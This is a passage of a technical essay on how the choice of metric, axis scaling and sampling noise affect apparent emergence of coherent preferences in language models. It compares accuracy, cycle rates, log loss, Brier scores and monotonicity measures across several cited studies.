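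| 50 | 2 | 94.6% | 95% |
| 60 | 4 | 98.4% | 98% |
| 70 | 8 | 99.58% | 100% |
| 80 | 16 | 99.89% | 100% |
| 90 | 32 | 99.97% | 100% |

A Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. It is exactly 1 between capability and the logarithm of r, but 0.86 between capability and the transitivity rate, even though r fully determines the transitivity rate. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is 1 in both cases. Rounding the transitivity rate leaves the Pearson correlation at 0.86, but it creates a three-way tie that lowers the rank correlation to 0.94. Neither correlation is defined for the three strongest models alone after rounding, because their scores are identical.

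The Pearson correlations with scale in *Utility Engineering*, 0.873 for confidence and 0.756 for accuracy, don't establish that scale affects confidence more strongly, because part of the difference could come from the shapes of the two scores. Rank correlations would remove the influence of shape. For cycles, they would also be the same whether researchers used the rate or its logarithm, except that a rate of zero has no logarithm.

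Sampling error still affects rank correlations near the ceiling. If researchers tested the two strongest imaginary models on 1,000 independent triads each, the model with r = 16 would match or beat the model with r = 32 about 44% of the time.

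## How continuous metrics change the shape of the scaling curve

When a score flattens near its limit, researchers can plot it on a scale that stretches the values there, or replace it with a continuous score. Both methods change the shape of the scaling curve, but some continuous scores make coherence appear later or more abruptly than it does when measured by accuracy.

### The same six models on five scales

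The table applies the single-choice formulas for accuracy and cycle rate to six hypothetical models that rank every option correctly. The ratio r doubles from each model to the next. Error is 100% minus accuracy. The log-odds use natural logarithms, and the last two columns use base-10 logarithms.

| r | Accuracy | Cycle rate | Log-odds of accuracy | Log of error | Log of cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
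| 0.25 | 57.8% | 23.6% | 0.31 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 20.2% | 0.61 | −0.45 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 12.9% | 1.10 | −0.60 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 5.4% | 1.75 | −0.83 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 2.47 | −1.11 | −1.79 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 3.19 | −1.40 | −2.37 |

Over the five doublings, accuracy gains 7, 10, 10, 7 and 4 points, a gentle S-curve. The cycle rate reaches the middle of its range at almost the same point, near r = 1, but it covers the middle 80% of its range in 3.2 doublings of r, compared with 5.3 for accuracy. On an ordinary axis, transitivity therefore seems to rise sharply between r = 0.5 and r = 2 and to be nearly complete by r = 4.

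On a logarithmic axis, the same cycle rates suggest the opposite. The logarithm falls by only 0.07 in the first doubling and by 0.58 in the last, so coherence seems to improve slowly at first and then faster, with no sign of a plateau.

The logarithm has this effect because, at high r, the error is close to 0.32/r and the cycle rate is close to 0.28/r², so each doubling of r lowers their logarithms by a constant 0.30 and 0.60, respectively. At low r, the logarithms are nearly flat because the error can't exceed 50% and the cycle rate can't exceed 25%. The log-odds of accuracy also rise slowly at first, by 0.29 in the first doubling and 0.72 in the last.

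To get a straight line throughout, a researcher would have to convert accuracy back into r, using r = tan(π(accuracy − 1/2)), and plot its logarithm. The conversion assumes a perfect ranking, so it counts any mistake in the ranking as noise. It also magnifies small errors near the ceiling, where an accuracy of 95% implies an r of 6.3 and 97% implies 10.6.

Even the growth of r in the table looks steady or sudden depending on how it is presented. On a linear axis, more than half of the rise from 0.25 to 8 comes in the last doubling, so the growth looks sudden and late. If the researcher instead reports the noise relative to the spread of utilities, which is 1/r, more than half of the fall comes in the first doubling.

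### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score both use the probability that the fitted utilities assigned to the option the model chose. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the Brier score is again the squared difference between that probability and 1. Lower values are better for both. The next table shows their averages for the same six models when every predicted probability is exactly right. In that case, the average Brier score is 1/4 − arcsin(r²/(1 + r²))/(2π), and the average log loss comes from numerical integration.

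| r | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 57.8% | 0.674 | 0.241 |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 0.320 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 0.174 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 0.089 | 0.028 |

Both continuous scores still improve along an S-curve, but later than accuracy does. Accuracy is halfway from chance to perfection at r = 1, the Brier score at about 1.6 and log loss at about 1.8. The Brier score's curve is also steeper than accuracy's, covering the middle 80% of its range in 4.4 doublings, so switching from accuracy to the Brier score would make apparent emergence slightly more pronounced.

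Accuracy against single choices has no real threshold once it is averaged. It equals the model's mean confidence, so it rises in proportion to the choice probabilities. The Brier score, however, barely responds to weak preferences. Raising a choice probability from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the expected score by 0.0025, and raising it from 0.55 to 0.60 lowers it by 0.0075. Accuracy against majority choices does have a threshold for each pair, so replacing it with a continuous score removes a real distortion.

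Log loss also rises steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak in 90% of trials, but the fitted utilities predict 99.9%. The average log loss is 0.692, almost the same as for a prediction of 50%, although the utilities correctly identify the favoured option. A prediction of 90% would give 0.325. The Brier score differs much less, at 0.100 for the prediction of 99.9% and 0.090 for the prediction of 90%, because a single squared gap can't exceed 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few badly overconfident predictions can dominate a model's average.

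Neither score separates coherence from decisiveness. The log loss falls from 0.50 at r = 1 to 0.17 at r = 4, although the ranking is perfect in both models. A noisy but consistent model can also score almost as badly as a cyclic one. The consistent model from the earlier sections, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, has a log loss of 0.655. The cyclic model, with 0.95 at each step, has a log loss of 0.693 because its best-fitting utilities predict 50% for every pair.

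A simple correction is to subtract the lowest log loss that any set of predictions could achieve, which depends only on how random the choices are. The remainder is practically zero for the consistent model and 0.49 for the cyclic one. It is also zero for every model in the table, so it doesn't improve merely because the noise shrinks. But a model choosing at random also scores zero, since equal utilities describe its choices perfectly, so researchers would have to report the remainder alongside a measure of decisiveness.

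### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Continuous scores need accurate estimates of the choice probabilities. Twenty answers per pair are seldom enough to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, although the log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

Reading the token probabilities directly avoids this problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the usual way of generating a token is exactly a random utility model. The model's raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, acts as that token's utility, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. When the answer is "A" or "B", the log-odds of "A" over "B" are the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly from models with public weights and estimated the same quantities from repeated answers for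 proprietary models. Reading the logits directly would work for most of the models in *Utility Engineering*.

The same result shows that r depends partly on temperature, a software setting. Halving the temperature doubles every log-odds and roughly doubles r, without changing the ranking. A model with r = 1 at temperature 1 would have an r of about 0.25 at temperature 4 and about 8 at temperature 0.125. The six rows of the table could therefore describe one model at six temperatures. Training that made all of a model's answers more extreme would have the same effect as lowering the temperature.

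Instability in the strength of preferences also affects measures based on it. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and their order of preference was relatively stable. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These shifts change which option a model chooses only when it is close to indifferent, so they affect r and log loss much more than fit accuracy.

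Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in weak models, which may give much of their probability to tokens other than "A" and "B". The ratio between the two letters' probabilities can still be calculated, but it then describes a choice the model seldom makes. Buchanan and Foster therefore report the total probability of the allowed answers as a separate score.

### Separating ranked from cyclic preferences

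Another continuous measure is the share of a model's preferences that no ranking could produce. It relies on the Hodge decomposition, which Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) use to study dominance among animals in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. The calculation starts with the log-odds that one option beats the other in each pair. An option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others divided by the number of options. The differences between these scores are the part of the log-odds that fits a ranking, and the remainder is cyclic. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared log-odds.

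The model that follows a loop with probability 0.95 has a cyclic share of 100%, and the noisy but consistent model has a share below 0.01%. Unlike log loss, the cyclic share doesn't change when all the log-odds double, so it doesn't improve with decisiveness alone, as long as researchers know the true probabilities.

A model can have a positive cyclic share without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). Its majority choices fit a ranking, but the cyclic share is 11% because additive utilities would require a stronger preference for A over C than for A over B or B over C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that intransitivity arises when the cyclic part dominates the ranked part. Okahara and colleagues note that counts of cyclic triads needn't rise steadily as preferences move further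 from a transitive pattern, so these counts can also mislead.

The cyclic share is very sensitive to noise when it is estimated from sampled answers. The log-odds of 500 options have 499 independent dimensions that fit a ranking and 124,251 that don't. Random errors spread over all of them, so a random chooser has an expected cyclic share of about 99.6%. If models with no cyclic preferences were tested on every pair, with twenty answers per pair, a rough calculation gives an apparent cyclic share of more than half at r = 0.25 and about a quarter at r = 0.5. The apparent share would fall as r rose, even though the true share was zero throughout. Okahara and colleagues limit this problem with a prior that pulls the estimated cyclic part towards zero unless the data clearly support it, and they report the uncertainty in each part.

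### The horizontal axis has a ceiling too

The shape of a scaling curve depends as much on the x-axis variable as on the y-axis variable. For the x-axis, Mazeika and colleagues use MMLU scores, which have a ceiling and also a floor of about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training computation doubles r and adds 1 to the log-odds that a model knows the answer to an MMLU question. Suppose also that the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

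| Computation (smallest = 1) | r | MMLU score | Accuracy of fitted utilities | Points of accuracy gained per MMLU point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 38.7% | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 0.5 | 53.3% | 64.8% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 97.8% | 96.0% | 1.10 |

Accuracy levels off after r = 2 when plotted against the logarithm of computation, but it keeps getting steeper when plotted against MMLU, because the exam score approaches its own limit even faster. With slightly different numbers, the two slowdowns would cancel and the plot against MMLU would be a straight line. The "steady" rise in fit accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a plateau against computation.

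The distortion is reversed among weak models. If coherence rose among models that hadn't yet reached the tipping point Du and colleagues found on MMLU, their points would form a nearly vertical line at 25%, the score expected from guessing. The charts in *Utility Engineering* mostly avoid this region, since their MMLU axis is labelled from 50% to 90%.

MMLU scores can also rank weak models in the wrong order. In Du and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between pre-training loss and performance was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, but only −0.804 on MMLU. When models guess on every question, their scores differ only by luck, so rescaling the axis can't recover their order.

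Pre-training loss would be a smoother axis. Du and colleagues suggest making its values comparable between models trained on different text by testing all the models on one public text and correcting for differences in vocabulary. For the existing data, plotting each model family separately against size or computation would be simpler. *Utility Engineering* lists seven sizes each of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, which is enough to show the rough shape of each family's curve.

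### The evidence from lotteries

The best reply in *Utility Engineering* to the artifact argument comes from an experiment with lotteries whose score has no threshold. A lottery is an option with an uncertain outcome, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. According to expected utility theory, a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, this lottery should have a utility of 1.

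Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of lotteries and outcomes from forced choices, then measured the mean absolute gap between each lottery's utility and its expected utility. The gap shrinks as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.874. They also tested implicit lotteries, where the model must supply the probabilities, for example by comparing the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the expected utility over individual candidates. The gap for implicit lotteries also shrinks as MMLU scores rise, but the correlation is weaker, at −0.676.

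This test requires more than a consistent ranking. If a lottery has utility 1 and offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 2, its utility equals its expected utility. Cubing all three utilities leaves the ranking unchanged, but the expected utility rises to 4 while the lottery's own utility stays at 1, so the gap grows from 0 to 3. A model could therefore rank every option without cycles and still fail the test, which makes the result hard to dismiss as another consequence of an all-or-nothing metric.

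However, the size of the gap depends on the unit of utility, which the choices don't determine. Multiplying every utility by ten makes the gap ten times as large. Researchers who model choices between gambles have to fix the unit explicitly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) puts utilities on a scale of fixed length, because otherwise the parameter for how closely choices follow utility would have no definite value. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the noise and the utilities together. It sets the noise to 1 only when each extra unit of a good adds the same utility.

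The preprint of *Utility Engineering* doesn't state which unit it uses for the lotteries, but it says the fitted utilities lie between about −3 and 3, which suggests a standard deviation near 1 for every model.

If the researchers had instead fixed the noise at 1, utilities would spread out as r grew, and a constant relative gap would look larger in stronger models. A falling gap would then understate the improvement. If they fixed the spread, part of the fall could come from noise alone. For a random chooser, the fitted utilities of lotteries and outcomes are unrelated, so the expected gap is 0.98 for utilities with a standard deviation of 1 and 50–50 lotteries over two outcomes. The vertical axis of the published chart runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so a model that chose at random would appear near the top.

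Noise probably doesn't explain the whole trend. A model with r = 0.15 would have a fit accuracy of about 65%, near the bottom of the published range. If it obeyed expected utility exactly and answered twenty times on each of about 36 pairs per option, its measured gap would be about 0.4 by a rough calculation. Under the same conditions, a model with r = 3 would have a gap below 0.05. If the published gaps really fall from about 1.0 to about 0.3, less noise could account for roughly half of the fall, but it couldn't explain why the weakest models' gaps are so far above 0.4 or why the strongest models' gaps are still about 0.3.

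Mazeika and colleagues could test this by shuffling the lotteries within each model, comparing each lottery's utility with the expected utility of a different one. Dividing the real gap by the shuffled gap would cancel the unit. Even then, the trend might partly reflect ability, because weighing outcomes by their probabilities requires arithmetic and evaluating implicit lotteries requires knowledge of the world. Models with higher MMLU scores probably have more of both.

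In a related experiment, Mazeika and colleagues built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to two end states with given probabilities. They measured how far the model's utilities differed from what they would be if it valued the starting states for where they lead. This loss fell substantially with scale. As a control, they made the probabilities unrealistic, for example so that working hard made a promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. Less noise should lower the loss in both versions, so noise alone can't explain the difference between them. The result supports the claim that the models' utilities reflect cause and effect, but it doesn't show whether coherence grows smoothly or suddenly.

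### What survives a change of metric

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every model's score preserves the order of the models, including any ties and reversals. If accuracy falls from one model to the next, its log-odds fall too. But the function can change the sizes of the steps between models almost without limit, and those sizes determine whether the curve shows a jump, a slope or a plateau. Given six models with rising scores, a researcher could choose a function that puts them on a straight line, or one that puts nearly the whole rise between any two neighbouring models.

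The rule holds only if the researcher applies the function to each model's finished score, rather than to each pair before averaging. Suppose model X picks its favoured option 76% of the time on every pair, while model Y is certain on half of the pairs and indifferent on the rest. With the best possible predictions, X has an accuracy of 76% and Y has 75%, so X looks better. But the log loss is 0.55 for X and 0.35 for Y, so Y looks much better. Both scores are valid, but they disagree because log loss gives more credit than accuracy does for certainty on some pairs.

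Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. Converting the log probability of the correct answer into a probability did not change its rank correlation with compute, but including the probabilities of the wrong answers weakened that correlation.

In the tables for the six imaginary models, accuracy, cycle rate, log loss and the Brier score depend only on r, so they all rank the models in the same order. If two scores rank real models differently and sampling error can't explain the difference, the models must differ in something besides r, such as the number of ties, the strength of their position bias or the share of their preferences that is cyclic.

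## What different metrics say about the same models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) computed several scores for the same real models, and the scores rank those models differently. They tested the claim that coherence emerges with scale and concluded that it doesn't.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "value ladders" from outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has seven versions, or tiers, of one outcome, with the original in the middle at T4. In one ladder, T4 is a human being happy for ten minutes, T1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and T7 is happiness more intense than that person has ever felt.

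The researchers left out outcomes that vary only in amount, such as sums of money, and outcomes with no clear better direction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tiers, and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders with three checks. For a ladder to pass the first two, GPT-5.5 had to choose the better tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put the seven shuffled tiers in exactly the right order. The third check, whether each step changed only the intended property, was lenient. Only nine ladders clearly passed it, but the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

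The main experiment paired each tier with 30 fixed comparison statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. Each pair had 20 trials, ten in each order, at temperature 0. For each ladder and statement, the choice probabilities of the seven tiers form a curve that should rise from T1 to T7. Each configuration has 3,000 of these curves. There are 16 configurations because six of the ten models ran both with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a question before it answers.

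### Four measures and four averages

Within-ladder accuracy comes from separate queries that each compare two tiers of the same ladder. Each ladder has 21 pairs of tiers, and the model sees each pair once in each order. Accuracy is the share of these 42 answers that pick the better tier.

The other three measures use the curves:

- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next.
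- Isotonic R² measures how closely a curve that never changes direction can follow the seven points. It equals 1 minus the squared gaps between the points and the fitted curve, divided by the squared gaps between the points and their mean. The researchers fit one rising and one falling curve and keep the better result.
- The ordered-trend test, known as the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, uses the individual trials. It tests whether the model picks the ladder option more often at higher tiers than chance would explain. The score is the share of curves with a significant rise (p < 0.05).

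Suppose a model picks the ladder option in 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 of 20 trials. The curve fails strict monotonicity because the count drops by one at T5, but its isotonic R² is 0.997 and its upward trend is highly significant.

The averages across configurations are 97.3% for accuracy, 59.5% for strict monotonicity, 0.932 for isotonic R² and 77.2% for significant trends. The models look almost perfectly coherent if judged only by accuracy, but often self-contradictory if judged only by strict monotonicity. Which models look better also depends on the measure. In the published table, strict monotonicity and the share of significant trends are correlated at −0.54, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

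### Three sizes of GPT-5.4

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes. Without reasoning, they scored as follows.

| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-ladder accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Ladders without a single error | 24% | 56% | 70% |
| Strict monotonicity | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Significant rising trends | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

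As models get larger, accuracy rises, strict monotonicity and isotonic R² rise and then fall, and the share of significant trends falls. The last three metrics are computed from the same answers, but accuracy comes from an easier task in which the model sees two versions of one outcome side by side. The contrast between accuracy and strict monotonicity therefore reflects a different question as well as a different metric.

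The first two rows do use the same answers, so comparing them shows how all-or-nothing scoring affects real data. From Nano to Standard, accuracy rises by 3.2 points while the share of flawless ladders almost triples. If errors were independent, the three models would complete 16%, 51% and 66% of ladders without an error. The actual shares are somewhat higher because errors cluster in certain ladders.

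Strict monotonicity is also all-or-nothing, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps do. Buchanan and Foster score a related property one pair at a time. Their monotonicity index is 1 if the model favours the better of two investments and 0 if it doesn't, so a mistake affects only that pair's score. If steps failed independently, the strict scores for Nano, Mini and Standard would correspond to 80%, 90% and 86% of steps passing. These differences are smaller than those between the strict scores, but Mini is still highest. Mini also scores highest on isotonic R², which gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring probably didn't create the drop from Mini to Standard.

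Ajayi and colleagues take this drop as evidence that coherence does not increase with scale. They add that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), score about as well on strict monotonicity as the standard GPT-5.4 does with reasoning (58.6%). They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

The results are evidence against the claim that larger models are always more coherent, but they are weak evidence about the general trend. Six of the 16 configurations use GPT-5.4, and the paper gives no parameter counts for that model's three sizes. It also gives no confidence intervals for the strict scores. If all 30 curves from a ladder tended to pass or fail together, the 12.8-point gap between Mini and Standard could be less than two standard errors. As Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, distillation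 also complicates the comparison, because distilled models differ in training as well as size.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points in Nano, 20.2 in Mini and 17.3 in Standard. With reasoning, Nano reached 58.2%, higher than either larger model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale and helps the weakest model most. The second conclusion depends partly on how improvement is measured, because reasoning removed the same share of failures in Nano and Mini (44%), and 29% in Standard.

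In other model families, the effect was small or negative. Strict monotonicity rose by 4.1 points in Opus 4.6 and 2.1 in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but fell by 8.8 in Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Output limits also differed, at 150 or 200 tokens for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 3,000 for the other families.

When the models reasoned, the share of significant rising trends fell in all six, so they became less coherent by that measure, even though five of them became more coherent by strict monotonicity. This could happen if reasoning led models to give the same answer at every tier more often, because a flat curve passes strict monotonicity but has no trend.

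### Why flat curves pass

The curve is flat at 1 if a model prefers every tier of a ladder to a fixed statement, and flat at 0 if the model always prefers the statement. Neither curve falls, so both pass. Such preferences can be coherent, since any amount of human happiness may be better than an asteroid strike. But these comparisons are too easy to reveal much, and using statements far better or worse than anything on the ladders would raise every model's score.

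Opus 4.6 may benefit from the fact that curves can pass strict monotonicity without rising significantly. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as "notably flat". With reasoning, it has the highest strict monotonicity of all configurations (80.1%) but the lowest share of significant trends (58.0%), so at least 22.1% of its curves must pass without a significant rise. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, which has the second-highest strict monotonicity (79.5%), that minimum is only 0.4%.

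In the extreme case, a model always answers "A", so all its curves are flat at 0.5 and its strict monotonicity is 100%. The problem would be clear from the other measures, since its accuracy would be 50% and it would have no rising trends. This is a good reason to report several measures together, as Ajayi and colleagues do.

### Why small dips fail

Sampling noise alone can make a consistent model fail a test that allows no dips. Suppose a model's true choice probabilities rise in equal steps from 20% at T1 to 80% at T7. With twenty independent answers per tier, its measured curve would have no dips only about 19% of the time, although the ordered-trend test would almost always detect a significant rise.

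Temperature 0 removes most of this noise. When *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses requests, a single run agreed with the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Twenty trials at temperature 0 therefore mostly repeat the same two answers, so many tiers will tie at 0, 0.5 or 1, and ties pass. A single stray answer can still lower a score from 1 to 0.95 and make an otherwise flat curve fail.

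The ordered-trend test also overstates significance when answers repeat, because it treats all trials as independent. Suppose a model picks the ladder option only at T7, and only in one of the two orders. The counts are then 0 at the other six tiers and 10 at T7, and the test gives a p-value far below 0.001. But only one of 14 distinct answers has changed, and a single changed answer would fall on T7 by chance one time in seven.

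Even a real dip need not be a contradiction in the ordinary sense. If a model picks the ladder option in 20 of 20 trials at T4 and 18 of 20 at T5, it still prefers both tiers to the statement. If it also prefers T5 to T4, the dip breaks the strict rule of strong stochastic transitivity, but a cycle appears only if the probability of choosing the ladder option falls from above one half to below it. The presentation slides for *Incoherent Values?* use such a cycle to illustrate the problem: T4 beats T3, T3 beats the fixed statement, and the statement beats T4. The strict score counts these cycles together with much milder dips.

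The study's supplement defines several measures that would help to separate them. One labels a curve erratic if the model's clear preference switches sides more than once. Another estimates how often resampling a curve's answers would produce no dips, and a third counts falls too large to be explained by sampling error. Ajayi and colleagues report no values for these three. The two that estimate sampling error would also work poorly at temperature 0, because they would treat a model's answers as twenty coin tosses even if it always answered "A".

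### The outlier without assistant training

GLM-4.5 Base is the only model in the study without assistant training. It has by far the lowest strict monotonicity (10.1%), but the second-highest isotonic R² (0.964) and the second-highest share of significant trends (87.4%). The slides for *Incoherent Values?* present its low strict monotonicity as strong support for the view that such models are mixtures of many possible personas, and that later training selects from these.

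Different measurement methods could explain much of the gap. The researchers read this model's log-probabilities directly, while the other models produced answers at temperature 0. Suppose a model's probabilities of picking the ladder option, in both orders, are 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. This curve fails when read directly because it dips from 0.92 to 0.91 at T3. At temperature 0, the same model would pick the ladder option every time, so its curve would be flat and would pass.

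The supplement doesn't explain how the researchers turned log-probabilities into curves, so this explanation is an inference, but the published figures support it. If a curve can take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, its smallest possible dip is 0.5, and a rising curve with such a dip has an isotonic R² of at most 0.917. For GLM-4.5 Base, where 90% of curves fail, this would limit the average to about 0.94, even if every curve without a significant rise fell perfectly from T1 to T7. The reported average is 0.964, so the model's curves must contain values other than 0, 0.5 and 1. The figures for the other 15 configurations are compatible with curves made only of those three values, but don't prove that the curves are like this.

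Mostly rising curves with small dips fit all three figures better than the supplement's reading, which is that a high isotonic R² with low strict monotonicity indicates a strong trend in the wrong direction. The ordered-trend test counts only rising trends, and 87.4% of this model's curves pass it.

Some of the gap may still be real. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice exam questions ten times at temperature 0.3. Llama 3 8B without assistant training gave the same letter at least nine times on 53% of questions, compared with 79% for the version with assistant training and 96% to 99% for three larger models. A model without assistant training may therefore be nearly indifferent more often, and small dips are more likely when it is. Ajayi and colleagues could check how much ties matter by replacing each of GLM-4.5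 Base's probabilities with the more likely answer and recomputing the score.

### How well the defence holds

Ajayi and colleagues call their main measure "deliberately unforgiving" but argue that it isn't too strict. Models' answers match the order of the tiers when they are asked about it directly, so a dip conflicts with a model's own answers. This argument is fairly strong. Even if every error in within-ladder accuracy involved neighbouring tiers, which make up 6 of the 21 pairs, models would on average have picked the better neighbour about 90% of the time. But they concede that some neighbouring tiers may still be too similar for a model to tell apart, in which case a dip would reflect the ladder's wording.

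Their second reply is a prediction test. For each ladder, they fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs of tiers and statements and used it to predict the choices on the rest. The regression estimates how hard each statement is to beat and how much each step up the ladder raises the log-odds of choosing the ladder option. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trial where the ladder option won has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen trial where it lost.

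The average AUC was 91.8%. It fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the tier labels 200 times and refitted the regression. The shuffled figure is above 50% because knowing which statements are hard to beat helps predict choices even with shuffled tiers. After a correction for testing many ladders, tier position improved the predictions significantly in 95.1% of cases. Models are therefore not choosing at random, and their response to the tiers carries over to pairs left out of the fit.

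The test doesn't show that strict monotonicity is a fair measure of incoherence. The regression uses the same step size for every tier, so its predictions for a given ladder and statement never change direction. If it predicts well, the choices must be close to a pattern without reversals. That is what one would expect if the original complaint were right and many failures were small departures from a consistent ranking.

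Across configurations, AUC and strict monotonicity correlate at 0.81, but much of this correlation has little to do with the tiers. Subtracting each configuration's shuffled AUC from its real AUC removes what the statements alone can predict, and the correlation with strict monotonicity then falls to about 0.25.

The third reply, from Ajayi and colleagues, is that noise alone would affect all subject categories equally. Without reasoning, average strict monotonicity was 68% on ladders about life and species but 38% on personal freedom. But noise changes more answers when options are close in value, and some categories may be closer in value to the 30 statements. The categories are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, which Ajayi and colleagues also single out as weak.

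They also set a standard of near 100% for a coherent model, which people may not meet on comparable tests. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 65 people chose between two kinds of imperfect budget at four magnitudes on each of three issues. On at least one issue, 30 of them changed their preference more than once as the magnitude grew. If people had answered at random, about seven in eight would have done so. The participants' answers were therefore far from random, but almost half of them would still fail under an all-or-nothing score.

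### Agreement and disagreement in other studies

Measures also diverge in tests that vary what a model stands to lose. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models six kinds of trade-off between scoring points and another objective, and increased the intensity from 0 to 10. Intensity had a statistically significant relationship with the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. The estimated point at which the model switches its choice was within the tested range in only 15 of those 23, and some estimates were as high as 68.83. The success rate is therefore 48% if every significant relationship counts, and 31% if the switch must also fall within the range.

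Models do better on a different test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found "highly consistent preferences" in five leading models across two ways of eliciting them. All five also gave donation advice in line with those preferences. These results are compatible with the ladder study. Agreement between two methods shows that a preference is stable, while the ladders test whether it responds correctly when an option improves. For example, a model could reliably favour the alligator over great happiness but mild happiness over the alligator.

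## Whether better scores mean a better ranking or only less noise

A model's cycle rate can fall because its choices have come to fit one ranking better, or because it follows the same ranking as before with less noise. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of questions or tasks and had each model carry out the one it chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted choice probabilities were further from one half. Wang and colleagues conclude that this confirms what Mazeika and colleagues found. But less noise around an unchanged ranking would produce both trends, so the trends don't distinguish between the two explanations.

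### Less noise and a better ranking

The table shows three ways a model's choices among A, B and C could change. Cutting the noise to a quarter makes every preference four times as large relative to the noise.

| Change | Chance of A over B, B over C, A over C | Mean confidence | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking, a quarter of the noise | 60%, 60%, 69% → 84%, 84%, 98% | 63% → 89% | 22% → 4% |
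| Same confidence, a better ranking | 80%, 80%, 20% → 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% → 80% | 52% → 16% |
| Same loop, a quarter of the noise | 60%, 60%, 40% → 84%, 84%, 16% | 60% → 84% | 28% → 61% |

In the first row, the model ranks A above B above C throughout and only becomes more decisive. In the second, it is as decisive as before, but it now prefers A to C, which removes the contradiction. In the third, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Less noise makes it produce this cycle more often, and with no noise it would do so every time.

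A long list can contain both noise and stable loops. Suppose 1% of triads are loops that a model always follows, and the rest fit the Thurstone model. As r rises from 2 to 4 to 8, the total cycle rate falls from 6.3% to 2.6% to 1.4%. A chart would show a large gain in coherence, although all the stable loops remain. Their share of the cycles rises from about a sixth at r = 2 to about 70% at r = 8.

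### What a null model adds

Researchers can separate the two causes by estimating how many violations noise alone would produce. They fit a single utility function to a model's choices and use it to simulate a chooser, called the null model, that answers the same questions the same number of times. The excess is the model's own violation score minus the average score over many simulations. The p-value is the share of simulations that score at least as high as the model. The main ladder score of Ajayi and colleagues has no such baseline.

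The result depends on which violations researchers count. If they ask about every pair once, count cycles and use a Bradley–Terry null model, they can hardly detect contradictions in a long list, because by Pokharel and colleagues' formula, cycles become rarer as the options' win totals, sᵢ, spread further apart.

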